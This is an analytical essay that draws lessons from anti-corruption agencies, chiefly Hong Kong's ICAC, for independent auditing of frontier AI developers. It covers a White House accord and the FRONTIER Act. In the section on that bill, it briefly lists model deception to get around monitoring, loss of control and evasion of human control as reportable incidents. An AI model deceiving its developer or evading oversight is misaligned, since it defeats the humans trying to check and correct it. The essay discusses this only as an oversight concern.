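# Lessons from independent anti-corruption agencies for external oversight of AI developers

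## Anti-corruption agencies and the outside checks on AI developers today

An anti-corruption agency is a permanent public body whose main task is to investigate corruption, prevent it, or educate people against it. Governments tend to set one up when the ordinary police and courts have failed to deal with officials who take bribes. The agency may have to investigate the same ministers and legislators who vote its budget, choose its head and can repeal the law it works under. Much of the writing on these agencies is therefore about how to build a body that can investigate people more powerful than itself, and how to keep it in existence.

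Overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of that problem. A handful of companies, the frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have published promises about how they will test their models and when they will hold one back, and outside organisations have begun to check whether the companies keep those promises. The company being examined often picks the examiner, pays it and decides what it may see. Anti-corruption agencies have decades more experience of such dependence, much of it bad, that can inform the design of AI oversight.

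### Types of agency

Agencies differ in the jobs the law gives them. Some only pursue cases. Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate, for example, investigates and prosecutes officials and leaves prevention to other bodies. Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), founded in 1974, combines investigation, prevention and education, and reformers elsewhere have often used it as a model. Other agencies work only on prevention and have no power to investigate crimes. The French Anti-Corruption Agency, created by a 2016 law, advises public bodies and inspects large companies to see whether they run the anti-bribery programmes the law requires. Its inspections are probably the closest match to the work of an AI auditor, who also checks whether a company's own controls exist and function.

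The number of anti-corruption agencies has grown steeply over the past three decades, according to U4's *Assessing compliance with the Jakarta Principles*, a brief from a Norwegian corruption research centre. Results have disappointed many observers. Critics say that some agencies talk but do little, and that politicians can use others against their opponents. An overseer can thus fail because it is too weak to punish anyone or because someone directs it to punish the wrong people.

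### The UN Convention and the Jakarta Principles

Part of the growth came from the 2003 UN Convention against Corruption. Article 6 requires each member country to have one or more bodies that prevent corruption by carrying out anti-corruption policies and spreading knowledge about prevention. Article 36 requires each country to have a body, or at least some people, specialised in fighting corruption through law enforcement. Both articles also require countries to give these bodies trained staff, resources and the independence to work free of undue influence. Countries do not have to put all this work in one agency, and neither article explains what a government must do to make a body independent.

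A meeting in Jakarta in November 2012 tried to supply that explanation. Two UN bodies, the Development Programme and the Office on Drugs and Crime, organised it with Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission. The 50 experts who attended, among them more than a dozen current and former agency heads, wrote the 16 Jakarta Principles. In plain words, these are:

1. Mandate: one agency, or several that coordinate, has clear responsibility for prevention, education, awareness raising, investigation and prosecution.
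2. Collaboration: the agency works with other state bodies, civil society, business and its counterparts abroad.
3. Permanence: the agency rests on a stable legal basis, such as the constitution or a special law.
4. Appointment: the process for choosing the head produces someone competent, impartial and outside party politics.
5. Continuity: when the head departs, the law passes the head's powers to an official inside the agency until a successor arrives.
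6. Removal: the head has secure tenure and can lose the post only through a legal procedure as demanding as the one for, say, a chief justice.
7. Ethical conduct: staff follow a strict code, and the agency enforces it.
8. Immunity: nobody can sue or prosecute the head or staff for carrying out their duties.
9. Remuneration: pay is good enough to attract enough qualified people.
10. Authority over human resources: the agency hires and dismisses its own staff, under clear rules.
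11. Adequate and reliable resources: sufficient money arrives on time and as planned, given the size and means of the country.
12. Financial autonomy: the agency manages its own budget, subject to normal accounting and audit.
13. Internal accountability: the agency has procedures and discipline to prevent misconduct by its own people.
14. External accountability: the agency obeys the rule of law and answers to outside mechanisms that guard against abuse of its powers.
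15. Public reporting: the agency formally reports on its activities to the public at least once a year.
16. Public communication: the agency deals with the public regularly, to keep up confidence in its fairness.

Most of the principles on the list, from permanence to financial autonomy, protect the agency from the people it investigates, while those on conduct, accountability and reporting help keep the agency from misusing its powers.

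The principles have no legal force. The international association of anti-corruption authorities endorsed them in 2013, and the countries that belong to the UN Convention have taken note of them in two resolutions. They rest on the drafters' experience, and as U4 points out, nobody has systematically tested whether agencies that follow them perform better. They are still useful as a checklist, because they turn a vague word like "independence" into questions that can be answered. U4's researchers have used them to build a grading scheme of 50 questions. On the one question about permanence, an agency scores zero if an executive decree created it, half a point if a law did, and a full point if the constitution did. This is because a president can withdraw a decree quickly, whereas a constitutional amendment needs broad agreement.

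### Safety commitments and who checks them

Anti-corruption agencies investigate conduct, and the equivalent subject for AI oversight is the safety commitment, a developer's published promise about testing, security, risk thresholds or conditions for releasing a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are collections of such promises that work in broadly similar ways. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It then describes how it will find out whether a model has that ability and promises certain safeguards if it does.

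An outside reviewer can check whether an AI developer kept a commitment, for example, whether it ran the tests it promised and had the safeguards in place on release day. The reviewer can also check whether the commitment was good enough. Anti-corruption investigators seldom face this second question, because legislatures have already defined bribery. AI developers write their own commitments and can rewrite them unless a law prevents it, so a finding that a developer complied may show only that its commitments were easy to meet.

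As of December 2026, several kinds of outsider do some of this checking. Auditors hired by the developer examine whether its safety claims are accurate and whether its practices match its descriptions of them. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, a Californian research organisation, measure what models can do and review some companies' risk assessments, with the companies' cooperation. Two government institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute, also test advanced models.

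Government testing in the United States depends on the companies' consent. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also tells federal agencies to develop benchmarks for the models' hacking abilities. It gave CAISI no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and a Commerce Department spokesperson would not answer questions about the omission. One person quoted by Axios thought developers had good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also an economic incentive to promote the models' capabilities, and considered this another reason for the government to be able to evaluate the models itself. Commercial pressure can also lead developers to play down a danger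 that might delay a release, so a government that relies on their accounts could be misled in either direction.

Some jurisdictions have gone further and legislated:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets up a state office to oversee them.
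- Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier model safety bill by June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* records.
- The European Union's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.

These regimes differ a good deal in what they let the overseer see, who picks the auditor, how they protect whistleblowers, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

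### The White House accord

The most prominent American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no basis in statute. Trump and six company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is owned by his company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

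The two-page text contains four commitments, which build on one another. First, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should run internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and its alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the whole structure, receive reports from both the internal team and the external assessor, and make sure the company fixes problems.

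The design resembles the way large listed companies oversee their accounts. They have internal controls, internal auditors who test them, an outside audit firm, and a board committee to which the auditors report. In the United States, securities law requires the company to hire the outside firm, and a public regulator inspects the firm's work. The accord has no such backing and, as Mascellino noted, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

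The accord would rank at the bottom of U4's measure of permanence because it lacks even the standing of an executive decree. It still has some value because six of the industry's most important companies have publicly accepted, with their leaders' signatures, that outsiders should examine their safety controls. A company that withdraws will have to explain why, and a legislature that later wants to require outside audits can cite the signatures.

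The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on one with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

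The order of these dates is a little odd, because the auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards have to exist. The companies will set those standards for themselves. The early start may be meant to let auditors help shape sensible standards, but an auditor who helps write the rules is poorly placed to criticise them later. Stan (2026) also observed, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that no date obliges the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline and still have no completed audit by the following summer.

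### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), would give outside checks on AI developers a basis in law. It would sort developers into three tiers by computing power and money. Companies in a higher tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
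| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a third party every year to audit compliance with it; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed organisation to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

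"Critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or use by emergency order.

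The middle and top tiers correspond to the two meanings of checking a commitment. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government, also checks whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, it is good enough if the mitigation ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Deciding this takes much more judgement than deciding whether an official took a bribe. Two honest assessors could reach very different conclusions, and an assessor who wanted to please a client could easily do so without stating anything false.

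Coverage could also shrink over time. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but the bill's provision on thresholds only allows raising them. A reasonable argument for this is that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms that pose little danger. But cheaper computing can also make a dangerous model cheaper to train, and the provision wouldn't let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds in response.

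Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which contained a three-year clause restricting state law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Supporters of strong oversight therefore face a trade-off, because a federal law could bring licensed assessors and emergency powers to the whole country but could also displace state laws that already bind developers.

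For now the trade is hypothetical, because the bill does not appear to have moved since the summer. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the last action as the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had yet reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, by which time the accord's auditors should already be at work.

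### The shared problem

In all of these arrangements, the party being overseen has some power over its overseer. A cabinet under investigation can cut an anti-corruption agency's budget, decline to reappoint its head or pass a law that strips its powers. A developer under the accord chooses and pays its auditor, and can look for a more agreeable firm if it dislikes the findings. METR and the government institutes do not depend on developers' fees in this way, but they need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. A government institute also depends on politicians, who may prefer to leave it out, as happened to CAISI in June. Even without a bribe, an agency head who hopes for a second term has a reason to go slowly on a minister's case, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to describe a weakness mildly while revenue, competitors and investors push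 the client to release early. The FRONTIER Act would shift some of this power to the Commerce Department, which would decide who may hold a licence, but the largest developers would still hire their own assessors from among the licensed firms.

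## How Hong Kong's ICAC was built and why it worked

Hong Kong's ICAC first targeted the colony's police force, which until then had been responsible for investigating its own corruption. Within four years, the ICAC had broken up most of the organised bribery in the force and survived a revolt by police officers that its work had provoked. Its history helps us judge which protections an overseer needs when the people it investigates can fight back.

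### Corruption inside the police

Bribery was part of ordinary life in Hong Kong in the 1960s and early 1970s. According to the ICAC's own history, ambulance crews asked for "tea money" before picking up a patient, and hospital attendants expected a tip for bringing a bedpan or a glass of water. The police could also sell protection to gambling, drug and prostitution rackets. Stephen Char, a former ICAC investigator, told the South China Morning Post that a station sergeant usually charged the local rackets a regular fee, which one policeman collected and the officers in the syndicate shared. Colleagues gradually excluded any officer who refused to join.

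Officers compared the system to a bus that they could get on, run alongside, or stand in front of. Standing in front meant reporting the corruption, which *Combating Corruption* (Hui, 2014) calls suicidal for an officer's career. Hui is a researcher at the ICAC, so his account of its achievements needs some caution, but retired police officers have told the same story about the bus.

Hong Kong had anti-corruption laws and investigators before the ICAC. The police had run an Anti-Corruption Branch since 1948 and later upgraded it to an Anti-Corruption Office. The 1971 Prevention of Bribery Ordinance gave the office much wider powers, including the power to make officials explain wealth that their salaries could not account for. But its investigators were police officers examining their own force. An AI developer's internal safety team has a similar problem, which is presumably why the White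 House accord adds an outside auditor.

### The Godber case

The case of Peter Godber, a chief superintendent, ended this arrangement. The police began investigating his finances in 1971, after learning that he had used a false name to open a Canadian bank account, but they made little progress. In the spring of 1973, when Godber was about to retire, the police commissioner received intelligence that he was sending large sums abroad. The Anti-Corruption Office contacted 480 banks within a month. It found that over five years Godber had deposited or sent abroad more than HK$624,000, almost as much as he had earned in his whole police career.

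The police then used the unexplained-wealth power for the first time and gave Godber a week to account for his money. They searched his home and car the same day. The papers they found raised the total to more than HK$4.37 million, about six times his career earnings, according to the ICAC's *Godber's Downfall*. The police could not arrest him before the week was up, so they asked immigration officers to stop him at the airport. On 8 June 1973, three days before the deadline, he used his police airport pass to bypass immigration control and flew to England via Singapore.

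The Anti-Corruption Office had built a good financial case against Godber in a few weeks. He was able to flee because the law gave him time and his job gave him the means. But many people suspected that officials had helped him, and a police unit could not persuade them otherwise. Students led large demonstrations under the slogan "Fight corruption, arrest Godber".

The governor, Sir Murray MacLehose, appointed a senior judge, Sir Alastair Blair-Kerr, to investigate. Blair-Kerr's first report covered the escape. In his second, he reviewed anti-corruption work more widely and reported that responsible bodies generally believed the public would never trust the government's intentions while the Anti-Corruption Office remained inside the police. In October 1973 MacLehose told legislators that the problem needed an organisation devoted to it full time and led by people of high rank. He called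 public confidence "a further and conclusive argument" for making the organisation independent of every government department.

The ICAC opened on 15 February 1974, with a commissioner who answered directly to the governor, Murray MacLehose. According to *It takes a whole society* (Johnston, 2022), some historians regard MacLehose as an ambitious reformer, while others think he was ambivalent about the agency and that the real pressure came from London.

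The new agency's first task was to get Godber back. England had no offence of possessing unexplained wealth, so Hong Kong could not extradite him for that and needed evidence of a particular bribe. The investigators had plenty of documents, but nobody would testify. One investigator, Wong Kwok-leung, later said this was partly because people were unsure about the new agency. Months into the investigation, a former police superintendent in prison for another bribery offence offered to help. He said he had watched Godber take HK$25,000 from a colleague who wanted a lucrative post in the Wan Chai district. The colleague also became a witness. English police arrested Godber in April 1974, and after an eight-month court battle he returned to Hong Kong in January 1975, where a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The government later abolished the grace period that had let him escape.

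Most of the documents in the case came from the earlier police search, so the ICAC's main contribution was to find witnesses and persist. The conviction also countered the criticism that the agency would catch only minor offenders.

### The three departments

The ICAC has had the same basic structure since the 1970s. Its Operations Department receives and investigates complaints, and can search premises, make arrests and examine bank accounts. The government's lawyers, not the ICAC, decide whether to prosecute. The Corruption Prevention Department studies how government departments and other public bodies work, and recommends changes that would make bribery harder. It also gives private companies free advice if they ask. The Community Relations Department teaches the public about corruption and encourages people to report it.

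Hui thinks Hong Kong got more out of this structure than its imitators did because the departments worked closely together. Suppose investigators find that officials have been selling faster decisions on a licence. Prosecution may deter those officials and their colleagues, but it doesn't remove the long queue and official discretion that made the bribes worth paying. The prevention staff can use the case to recommend simpler procedures and clear criteria for approval. *Combating Corruption in Hong Kong*, a paper by Lo, a senior ICAC investigator, describes both as standard advice, because shorter queues and less discretion take away the reason to pay.

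The community relations staff can use the same case. Lo reports that the ICAC and a television station had turned real investigations into 13 drama series. Programmes like these show viewers what an offence looks like and that reporting one can have results. Some viewers then complain, often at one of the department's regional offices. Their complaints go to Operations and also help the prevention staff decide what to examine. In 1977 the prevention staff completed 71 studies, based mainly on information from the public, the committee that considered corruption reports, and the organisations concerned, according to *Public Order*, a chapter of the colonial government's yearbook.

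### Staff and money

Hui put the ICAC's budget in the early 2010s at slightly more than US$100 million a year, or about US$15 per resident, which he described as among the highest rates in the world. The agency had about 1,300 staff at the time.

The ICAC has grown since. The Hong Kong Government's *Head 72 — Independent Commission Against Corruption* (2026) sets aside HK$1,413 million for the 2026–27 financial year, which is about US$180 million, or roughly US$24 for each of the city's 7.5 million people. The agency will have around 1,550 posts, about one for every 4,800 residents.

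The ICAC says it puts equal emphasis on enforcement, prevention and education, but it spends most of its money on enforcement. Operations will receive 78% of the 2026–27 budget, prevention 7%, and the two community programmes a combined 15%. This doesn't necessarily mean prevention is a low priority, because surveillance and long investigations cost far more than reviewing a licensing procedure. But a government that copied the ICAC's structure and funded mainly the cheaper parts would create a very different agency.

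### Early cases and results

The ICAC took 108 cases to trial in 1974 and 218 in 1975, according to figures from the corruption scholar Robert Klitgaard quoted in the magazine For A Change. In 1976 it began an offensive against the syndicates.

The ICAC's best-known syndicate case started with heroin dealers at the Yau Ma Tei fruit market. The police Narcotics Bureau raided the gang in August 1976 and found records of bribes. Three of the suspects then offered to tell the ICAC which officers had taken the money. Three traffickers agreed to testify after their drug convictions, and the ringleader's prison term fell from 18 years to 11. On 19 and 21 September 1977, the ICAC arrested 87 police officers, more people than it had ever detained in one operation, according to its *Chronicle* of the case.

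By early 1978 the agency's investigations had led to the conviction of more than 130 police officers, according to *Police corruption* (1978), a note by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office. *Public Order* reported that all the major syndicates were believed to have stopped operating by the end of 1977, having either gone dormant or broken into smaller, less profitable groups.

Later figures suggest a lasting change. The table combines figures from Hui and Johnston with the ICAC's (2026) figures for last year, which exclude election complaints.

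| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption complaints in the year | 3,189 (1974) | 1,780 (2025) | Johnston; ICAC |
| Complaints from people who gave their names | 35% (1974) | 71% (2025) | Johnston; ICAC |
| Complaints about government departments | 86% (1974) | 30% (2013) | Hui |
| Complaints about the police | 45% (1974) | 9% (2013) | Hui |
| Survey respondents who would not tolerate corruption | 36.7% (1993) | 90% (2002) | Johnston |

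The number of complaints is the hardest of these to interpret, because a fall can mean either less corruption or less trust in the agency. The total has moved in both directions, exceeding 4,000 in some years after 2000. The share of complainants who give their names is better evidence of trust, because someone who expects retaliation is unlikely to sign a complaint. The shift away from complaints about the police fits the other evidence that the syndicates collapsed. The survey figures come from the ICAC's own polling, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought proper.

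Fewer people are now prosecuted in ICAC cases. According to Hui, an average of 380 people a year were charged between 1984 and 1993, while the Hong Kong Government counted 207 in 2024 and 175 in 2025. Courts convicted 171 people in 2025, some of them in cases begun in earlier years. Hong Kong ranked 12th least corrupt of 182 places in the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks places by how corrupt they seem to experts and businesspeople. No index of this kind covers the years before 1974, so the size of the original improvement is impossible to measure.

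### The police revolt and the amnesty

The fruit market arrests alarmed officers across the force, many of whom had taken money at some point. On 28 October 1977 about 4,000 off-duty police gathered at their headquarters with a petition that two-thirds of the force had signed. They objected to dawn raids and to the use of convicted criminals as witnesses. About 40 then marched to the ICAC's offices in Hutchison House, smashed doors and windows, and beat up five staff.

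A week later some officers were talking of refusing to work unless they received an amnesty. MacLehose granted one, and explained why at a meeting in London that month, minuted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Record of Conversation* (1977). The police commissioner had judged that he could not rely on his men to act against the dissidents, even with the army's support. MacLehose thought the announcement could not wait until the next day, so he made it on the evening of Saturday, 5 November.

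From then on, the ICAC would not normally act on offences committed before 1 January 1977. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Official Report of Proceedings* (1977) sets out the exceptions:

- people whom the ICAC had already interviewed and accused of an offence, probably no more than 200 in the police force;
- people already subject to an arrest warrant;
- people outside Hong Kong;
- offences so "heinous" that the public would not tolerate inaction, on which the ICAC had to consult the governor first.

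The amnesty covered the police, the rest of the public service and private citizens. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Disturbances by police in Hong Kong* (1977) records that MacLehose made a second concession, a committee to monitor the ICAC's operations and investigate complaints against it.

The amnesty forced the ICAC to drop 83 investigations, some of them into large syndicates, leaving 203. Char recalled it as a huge blow to morale. Complaints from the public fell from 1,700 in 1977 to 1,234 in 1978. The amnesty cannot explain most of the decline since 1974, although Johnston links the low figures of these years to it. The 1977 total was already little more than half the 1974 total, and only eight weeks of 1977 came after MacLehose's announcement.

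The officers already under investigation gained nothing from the amnesty, and tried to keep the protest going until the government dropped their cases too. MacLehose refused. On 7 November, he called an emergency session of the Legislative Council and warned that if he gave way again, the protesters would next demand the suppression of the ICAC itself. Within half an hour, the council passed a bill that let the police commissioner dismiss disobedient officers on the spot. Representatives of all ranks had pledged their loyalty earlier that day, and the force went back to normal work.

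The agency survived partly because the amnesty split its opponents. Most police officers no longer had a reason to fear it, and those who still did were too few to stop the force from working. MacLehose also left the agency's powers intact when he gave up past cases. The agency kept its staff and pending cases, and it could investigate anything that happened from January 1977 onwards. In 1978 courts convicted 18 people in the fruit market case.

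The timing of the amnesty also helped. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the ICAC's commissioner had assured MacLehose that no major syndicates remained in the police, so the government could argue that the worst was over. That assurance may have been optimistic, since it suited everyone involved and the ICAC had arrested the 87 officers only weeks earlier. Even so, an amnesty in 1974 would have done much more damage, because the new agency would have had few results and little public support.

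The public's reaction mattered a good deal. MacLehose thought he could not use the army, so he planned to isolate the hard core by rallying public opinion against them. Newspapers and professional bodies strongly supported him. Afterwards the ICAC still had to regain the trust it had lost. Its community relations staff knocked on doors, often in the evenings when people were home from work, to tell residents that the agency was still operating. The colonial government faced no elections, but the historian Florence Mok found that it covertly tracked public opinion and that the results influenced policy.

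### Independence after 1997

Since Hong Kong returned to Chinese rule in July 1997, the ICAC's commissioner has answered to the territory's Chief Executive, whom Beijing appoints. Article 57 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, requires this accountability and states that the agency shall function independently. This constitutional status would earn full marks on U4's question about permanence, but the article also makes the agency accountable to the person it may find hardest to investigate.

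A 2023 article in the *European Political Science Review* argues that public support protected the ICAC after the handover. According to the article, attacking an agency that people trust is politically damaging for a government they distrust. The article uses data on complaints, investigations, prosecutions and convictions, hand-coded from the agency's annual reports from 1974 to 2019. It compares these with the ICAC's yearly surveys of about 1,500 residents, which began in 1992, and with separate polls about the government.

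In years when support for the ICAC was above its median, it carried out an average of 3,251 investigations, against 2,319 in other years. The average was highest, at 3,775, when support for the ICAC was high and the government's rating was low. In surveys from 1994 to 2009, people who rated the ICAC one point higher on a five-point scale of effectiveness were more willing to report corruption to it. The increase was 6.5 percentage points among people who thought corruption was widespread in government, and 2.7 points among everyone else. Those who distrusted the government were also less keen to restrict the ICAC's powers. These differences between the two groups appeared mainly after 1997.

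The survey results support the claim that many people valued the ICAC as a check on a government they doubted. The evidence linking public support to actual independence is weaker. Support for the agency never fell below 95%, according to the *Online Appendix for Differential Public Support and the Independence of Anti-corruption Agencies* (2023), so even the years classed as low support had near-unanimous approval. The regressions on yearly data use 26 observations, and the appendix notes their limited statistical power. The ICAC must also investigate every complaint that contains enough information to act on, so if trust leads more people to complain, investigations will rise even if the agency is no freer to pursue powerful suspects.

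Two cases suggest that the ICAC was politically independent. In 2012 it arrested Rafael Hui, formerly the government's second most senior official, and a court later sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. In 2015 it charged Donald Tsang, a former Chief Executive, who was convicted but eventually won his appeal. An agency under tight political control would probably have left both men alone, although both were out of office by then.

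A dispute in 2016 raised the harder question of whether the agency could investigate a serving leader. The ICAC was investigating payments that Leung Chun-ying, then Chief Executive, had received from a business deal and reportedly not declared. In July its commissioner, Simon Peh, removed Rebecca Li, the acting head of operations. The stated reason was underperformance. Another principal investigator, Dale Ko, resigned, and so many staff boycotted the annual dinner in protest that the agency had to postpone it, as Johnston recounts. Peh said the decision was his alone, and no public evidence shows that Leung had any part in it. But people had reason to wonder, because Peh reported to Leung while Li's department was investigating him.

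Politics in Hong Kong has changed a lot since the study's data end. Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and the ICAC now enforces an election law that makes it an offence to urge people not to vote. The Standard reported that around the 2025 Legislative Council election, the ICAC arrested 11 people under that provision and obtained a warrant for a 24-year-old man over a social media comment. The ICAC has long policed elections and the arrests followed current law, but they are likely to affect how the government's critics see the agency. In 2025 the ICAC also announced that it would complement national anti-graft policy, which makes it harder for the agency to present itself as separate from the government in Beijing.

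Officials reject the idea that any of this has compromised the agency. The ICAC describes Article 57 as a constitutional guarantee against interference, and cites Hong Kong's international rankings as proof of a robust rule of law. In June 2026 its advisory committees, whose members the Chief Executive appoints, said that it had done its work professionally and that public trust remained strong. After the deadly fire at the Wang Fuk Court housing estate, the ICAC nearly doubled the number of investigators working on corruption in building maintenance, and it has charged seven people and two companies involved in the estate's renovation. These cases and rankings show that the ICAC can still deal with ordinary bribery, but they are little evidence that it could pursue a serving Chief Executive.

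### Rival explanations

Something about Hong Kong other than the ICAC's design must have contributed to the agency's success, because many governments have copied the design and Hui admits that many of the copies are far from effective. Design is still the most popular explanation, and the Godber case gives it some support. The police had the 1971 law and much of the evidence, but witnesses came forward only after an independent body took over.

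Political backing was probably essential. *Success Factors for Smashing Corruption and New Approaches to Sustain Probity Culture*, a paper by Leung, an ICAC officer, lists it first, together with the rule of law. MacLehose gave the agency direct access to himself and refused to make further concessions after the amnesty. The amnesty also shows the limits of his support, which gave way for a weekend when he thought he might lose control of the police.

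The rule of law helped the ICAC's investigations lead to punishment. Judges in England and Hong Kong decided Godber's case on the evidence, and in the late 1980s the ICAC prosecuted a senior government prosecutor who had approved its cases. But Hong Kong also had working courts during the worst years of police corruption, and they could do little until someone brought them evidence.

Better pay may have made honesty easier. An inspector in the early 1970s earned HK$1,400 a month, and one recalled that a senior officer offered him an extra HK$200 a week to "play the game". Char says that police pay, conditions and recruitment improved in the years after the revolt. If the major syndicates had stopped operating by the end of 1977, those improvements came too late to explain their collapse, though they may have helped keep them from returning.

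Johnston puts the most weight on public trust. He argues that free-standing agencies are unlikely to succeed alone, and that the ICAC succeeded because it spent decades persuading people to take part. He cites surveys in Hong Kong and a large city in mainland China, where people disapproved of corruption to a similar degree. About 70% of Hong Kong residents said they would report it, compared with only 32% of people in the mainland city. Disapproval seems to help an agency little if people doubt it will protect them or act on their reports.

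This is persuasive, but trust partly resulted from the other factors. People sent the ICAC more than 3,000 complaints in its first year, most of them anonymously, before it had achieved much. Their confidence grew as they saw the ICAC bring down Godber and the syndicates, which took money, legal powers and a governor willing to accept the consequences. Trust then brought in better information and made the agency harder to attack. Each factor seems to have strengthened the others, and we cannot tell from one city's history how much any of them contributed on its own.

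An overseer of AI developers would find it hard to get similar complaints from the public. Hong Kong's residents knew about corruption because they paid the bribes. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell whether it skipped a safety test it had promised to run, so complaints would have to come mostly from its employees.

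## What studies show about which features make agencies effective

Comparing many agencies might separate causes that are hard to tell apart in Hong Kong's history. More than 150 countries had at least one anti-corruption agency by 2015, according to *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* (Jenkins, Maslen and Bak, 2021), a review for the campaign group Transparency International. But experts recommend particular designs with much more confidence than the evidence supports.

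### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

People who pay or take bribes hide it, so nobody can measure how much bribery an agency has prevented. The number of cases an agency brings is a poor substitute because it rises both when investigators get better at finding corruption and when there is more corruption to find.

Conviction rates have a different flaw, because an agency can choose cases it is sure to win. Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission had a 100% conviction rate against leading officials in its early years, partly because it concentrated on simple bribes that it could prove with wiretaps and sting operations, arguably at the expense of more complicated frauds. Abdul Tejan-Cole, a former commissioner of Sierra Leone's agency, rejects judging agencies by how many "big fish" they convict. In his preface to *Effectiveness of Anti-Corruption Agencies in West Africa*, a review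 of six countries by Badet, Damiba and colleagues (2016), he argues that agencies cannot fight corruption alone and do better when they fit well into the rest of government.

Most cross-country studies use indices of perceived corruption, which have some connection with how people behave. *Anti-Corruption Agencies* (Schulz, 2015) cites research that found a strong correlation between the indices and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. But perceptions can get worse when an agency is doing its job, because a series of arrests may persuade people that corruption is everywhere. The indices also change very little over time. An agency could clean up a customs office or a police force without any visible effect on the national score.

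Governments also choose when to create an agency. *Anticorruption Agencies in Democracies* (Chrun 2019) covers 91 democracies between 1987 and 2016 and counts 60 new agencies. Chrun argues that lawmakers create one when the public perceives a lot of corruption and they need to show that they are acting. Comparing countries with and without agencies could therefore make agencies look useless or harmful, just as hospitals would look harmful if we compared their patients' health with everyone else's. Comparing the same country before and after could instead make an agency look too effective, because one created at the height of a scandal may look responsible for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

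The same difficulty affects research on agencies' powers. Chrun found that governments were more likely to give an agency powers to investigate and prosecute where more international campaign groups were active. If corruption then falls, either the agency's powers or the campaign groups could have caused the drop.

Evaluating AI oversight will raise similar problems. If developers had to report safety incidents, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, a rise in reports could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become better at noticing incidents and reporting them.

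### Whether creating an agency reduces corruption

The largest before-and-after comparison covers 99 countries. According to Jenkins and colleagues, Alina Mungiu-Pippidi and Ramin Dadasov compared corruption ratings for the ten years before and after each country created its agency, and found no significant improvement on average. The ratings came from a commercial guide to political risk, which critics say measures how much political risk corruption creates rather than how much corruption there is.

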